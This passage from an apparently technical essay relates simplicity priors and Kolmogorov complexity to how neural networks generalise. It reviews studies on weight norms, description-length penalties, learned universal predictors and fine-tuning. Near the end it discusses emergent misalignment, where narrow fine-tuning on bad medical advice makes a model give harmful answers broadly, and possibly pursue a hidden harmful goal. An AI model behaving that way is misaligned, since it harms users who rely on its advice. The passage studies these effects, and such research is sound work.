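Running time is another difference. A network with a trillion weights performs about two trillion ($2^{41}$) arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word. The planner in the previous section compared $2^{160}$ sequences of actions before every move, so no setting of the weights would let the network run it in one pass. Writing out intermediate reasoning gives the network more steps, but even a million times as many steps would bring the total to only about $2^{61}$ operations.

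This limit acts like a much stricter version of the speed prior. It excludes the most extreme goal-optimal policies, such as playing perfect chess by exhaustive search, but still allows a planner that looks only five actions ahead. It therefore weakens the worry about unlimited optimisation more than it weakens Krueger's original worry about a roughly human planner with a slightly wrong goal.

A preference for simplicity can also be too strong. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that transformers' extreme simplicity bias prevents them from learning from specially constructed noisy datasets. In a universal predictor, a simpler rival explanation starts with a fixed advantage, which the evidence eventually outweighs. But a network that kept mistaking a complicated rule for noise might miss a demonstrator's complicated but consistent habits, however many examples it saw.

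### Small weights and short programs

Engineers often add a penalty that keeps weights small, known as weight decay, and networks trained with it tend to generalise better. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a link between small weights and short programs. The theorem covers transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and store every weight as a multiple of a fixed step $\delta$. For any function $f$ that a program can compute on every input,

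$$\min_{\theta\,:\,F_\theta=f}\frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p}\ \sim\ \frac{K(f)}{\log_2K(f)}$$

$\theta$ is the weights, $F_\theta$ is the function they compute, and $\|\theta\|_p^p$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, each raised to the power $p$. The symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows.

The logarithm comes from the positions of the nonzero weights. To turn a network into a program, we list its nonzero weights and their positions, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits per weight for $n$ nonzero weights. To turn a program into a network, Musat encodes the program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights and adds a small circuit that reads and runs it. A million-bit program then needs about 50,000 nonzero weights of the smallest size, each encoding about 20 bits.

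The difference between two lengths can be large even as their ratio approaches 1. Two networks whose lengths differ by 1% at a million bits are 10,000 bits apart, so we can't use the theorem to predict which of two policies will be selected when one is 60 bits shorter. The theorem also describes only the best possible network, with the penalty adjusted to the difficulty of the task, and doesn't show that training finds that network.

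The theorem also does not make random weights a universal prior. Musat considers ever larger networks of this kind with independently drawn weights. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, almost none of the networks have small weights overall, and if it stays finite, almost all of them output nothing. So the agreement that Mingard and colleagues found for small networks without loops need not extend to networks that can run any program.

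Experiments with stored fractions show why the fixed step size matters. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) compared penalties on networks that predict the next symbol in strings with strict rules, such as matched brackets. The penalties included the sum of squared weights, called L2, and the length of the network's description. For each task, they took a network that solved it perfectly and used it to seed a search that changed both the weights and the structure.

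A small weight can take many bits to describe. For example, 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, is smaller than 1/10 but has a longer code. The table gives the length of the final network and how far its code length for the test data exceeded the best possible.

| Task | Perfect network | Chosen with length penalty | Chosen with L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's | 139 bits | 139 bits, 0.1% worse | 600 bits, 11.4% worse |
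| Matched round brackets | 113 bits | 113 bits, 0.1% worse | 1,140 bits, 10.7% worse |
| Matched round and square brackets | 579 bits | 327 bits, 2.0% worse | 2,248 bits, 21.3% worse |
| A small fragment of English | 870 bits | 414 bits, 2.0% worse | 1,330 bits, 21.0% worse |

With the L2 penalty, the search moved from a perfect solution towards longer networks that fitted chance patterns in the training data. The differences were much smaller when the structure stayed fixed, at around 1% for the round brackets. Ordinary gradient training also moved away from the perfect networks. It can't use the length penalty because description length doesn't change smoothly.

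The third row illustrates the trade-off behind the crossover formula. The chosen network is 252 bits shorter than the perfect one and needs only about nine more bits to encode the training data. At that rate, it would take about 29 times as much data for the perfect network's total description, counting both network and data, to be as short as the chosen one's.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a length penalty for transformers that gradient training can use. They prove that a penalty of this type achieves nearly the best possible compression if training finds the minimum and the network is large enough. They tested their penalty on parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. One network started from weights they had set by hand to solve the task.

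| Starting weights | What training minimised | Length of the network | Correct on training strings | Correct on new test strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Errors only | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Errors and length | 2,800,000 bits | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Errors and length | 870 bits | 100% | 100% |

The networks had to generalise to test strings of new lengths, and guessing would get half of them right. Training from random weights missed a solution whose description was more than 3,000 times shorter, even though shortness was part of the objective. Shaw and colleagues traced a similar failure in a simpler network partly to how the penalty adapted during training. A universal predictor would give the short solution nearly all the probability, whereas gradient training can only reach solutions that a series of small improvements leads to.

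### Training a network on random programs

Engineers can try to teach a network to weigh programs by length instead of relying on a built-in bias. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran randomly generated programs and trained networks to predict their outputs one symbol at a time. Random programs also define Solomonoff's predictor, so a network that learned the statistics of their outputs perfectly would give the same forecasts, except where limits on computing made them differ.

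The programs were tightly limited to a language with seven instructions, 1,000 steps, 200 memory cells and 256 printed symbols. Each network trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences. Larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat a loose benchmark that Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated from the programs that generated the sequences. Errors grew with the length of those programs, as one would expect from Solomonoff's bound.

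In a separate test, the data came from random rules in which each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. Context tree weighting gives the best possible forecasts for such data by averaging over all the rules. After training on such data, the largest transformer matched these forecasts almost exactly. This is good evidence that a network can learn to average over many hypotheses within a restricted family. The evidence that networks can weight hypotheses by program length in general is weaker. The transformers trained on random programs did only slightly better than guessing on a set of algorithmic tasks, and transformers failed to generalise from sequences of 256 symbols to sequences of 1,024.

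Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks imitate the universality of Solomonoff induction. They add that ordinary language models have an advantage, because people wrote their training data and random programs rarely resemble human tasks. This difference matters for an imitator. The network in the experiment learned to favour short programs because short programs produced its data, rather than a person or a planner with a goal. A network trained on human writing would instead learn which explanations are common among people who write.

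### Fine-tuning starts from what the model already knows

Engineers usually build an imitator by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. If $m$ is the existing model, the relevant complexity of a policy $\pi$ is $K(\pi\mid m)$, the length of the shortest program that computes $\pi$ given $m$. Describing a person might take a million bits from scratch, but only a few dozen if $m$ already contains a good model of someone similar.

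The starting model can also determine which explanation is chosen when several fit the demonstrations equally well. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model helped reconstruct the rules of small simulated environments from demonstrations. In one environment, a gripper moved along a row, and the description left out what happens at the edge. None of the 780 demonstrated steps pushed the gripper into a wall, so a rule that blocks the move and a rule that returns the gripper at the opposite end fitted the data equally well.

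Eight of ten runs nevertheless recovered the correct rules, including the blocked move. The paper suggests that the model's prior may favour that convention. Program length probably doesn't explain this, since "stop at the last cell" and "continue from the first cell" take about as many bits, but walls that stop things are more common in what people write. Letting the system act didn't reliably lead it to the correct rule either. In three runs that began with exactly the right model, later revision introduced the wrong rule, and only one of the three had recovered by the end. These results concern models of the environment, but the same kind of tie arises between policies.

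### Narrow examples and broad traits

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on examples of bad medical advice. The examples fit a narrow policy, which gives bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else, and a broad one, which gives bad advice about everything. If the shortest way to describe the narrow policy is to take the broad one and add "only in medicine", then

$$K(\text{narrow}\mid m)\ \approx\ K(\text{broad}\mid m)+K(\text{medicine}\mid m)$$

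If the restriction takes 20 bits to describe, a universal predictor gives the broad policy about a million times the weight of the narrow one. Further medical examples don't change this ratio, but examples of good advice about cars or cooking would reduce it. If the broad policy gives each such example a probability of one half, 20 of them make the two weights about equal.

Models do sometimes generalise like this. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on a wide range of unrelated questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training on one such task to look for a narrower solution. None of their successful runs behaved better on the broad questions while fitting the training examples equally well or better. We would expect this if the broad solution were simpler, but also if training could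 reach it more easily for some other reason.

Zhang and colleagues also found that they could predict how badly the model would answer the test questions after fine-tuning from its internal activity before fine-tuning, when it had read only the questions. The starting model therefore already determines much of the result. The bad behaviour is broad but uneven, which looks more like copying a loosely defined type of person from the original training text than consistently pursuing a harmful goal. However, these measurements don't rule out a harmful goal that only some questions bring out.

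In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined how training on one value affects others. They took 66 values from the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its models should behave. For 49 of them, they fine-tuned four base models in two ways: on pairs of answers in which one fitted the value better, and on written examples of the value. They then tested each model on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions.

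Their score measures how much of the possible change took place. If a model acts on a value in 60% of the relevant scenarios before training on another value and in 80% afterwards, the score is 0.5, because the rate rose by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points. If the rate instead falls from 60% to 30%, the score is −0.5.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted how training on one affected the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it applied the values predicted this much better, at 0.45. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects of training are not.

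This supports the idea that whether a change is small depends on the model's own representations, not on how briefly people can state a value in English. It isn't direct evidence of a preference for short programs, because two values may share weights inside the model, so that a small adjustment for one changes the other even if training doesn't favour simplicity. The patterns of similarity were alike across the base models, with an average correlation of 0.84, possibly because all of them learned from similar human writing.

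The result looks more like acquiring a character with linked traits than adopting a single goal, and the trainer may not want all of those traits. Liu and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

A model can differ from its demonstrator in the same way. Suppose a doctor writes bad medical advice as an exercise for students, who have to find the errors. A model that copied the doctor would give patients good advice, and a learner that inferred the doctor's values would try to help the students learn. But if the record contains only the exercise, the shortest change to an existing model may be to make it imitate someone careless or malicious instead of the doctor.
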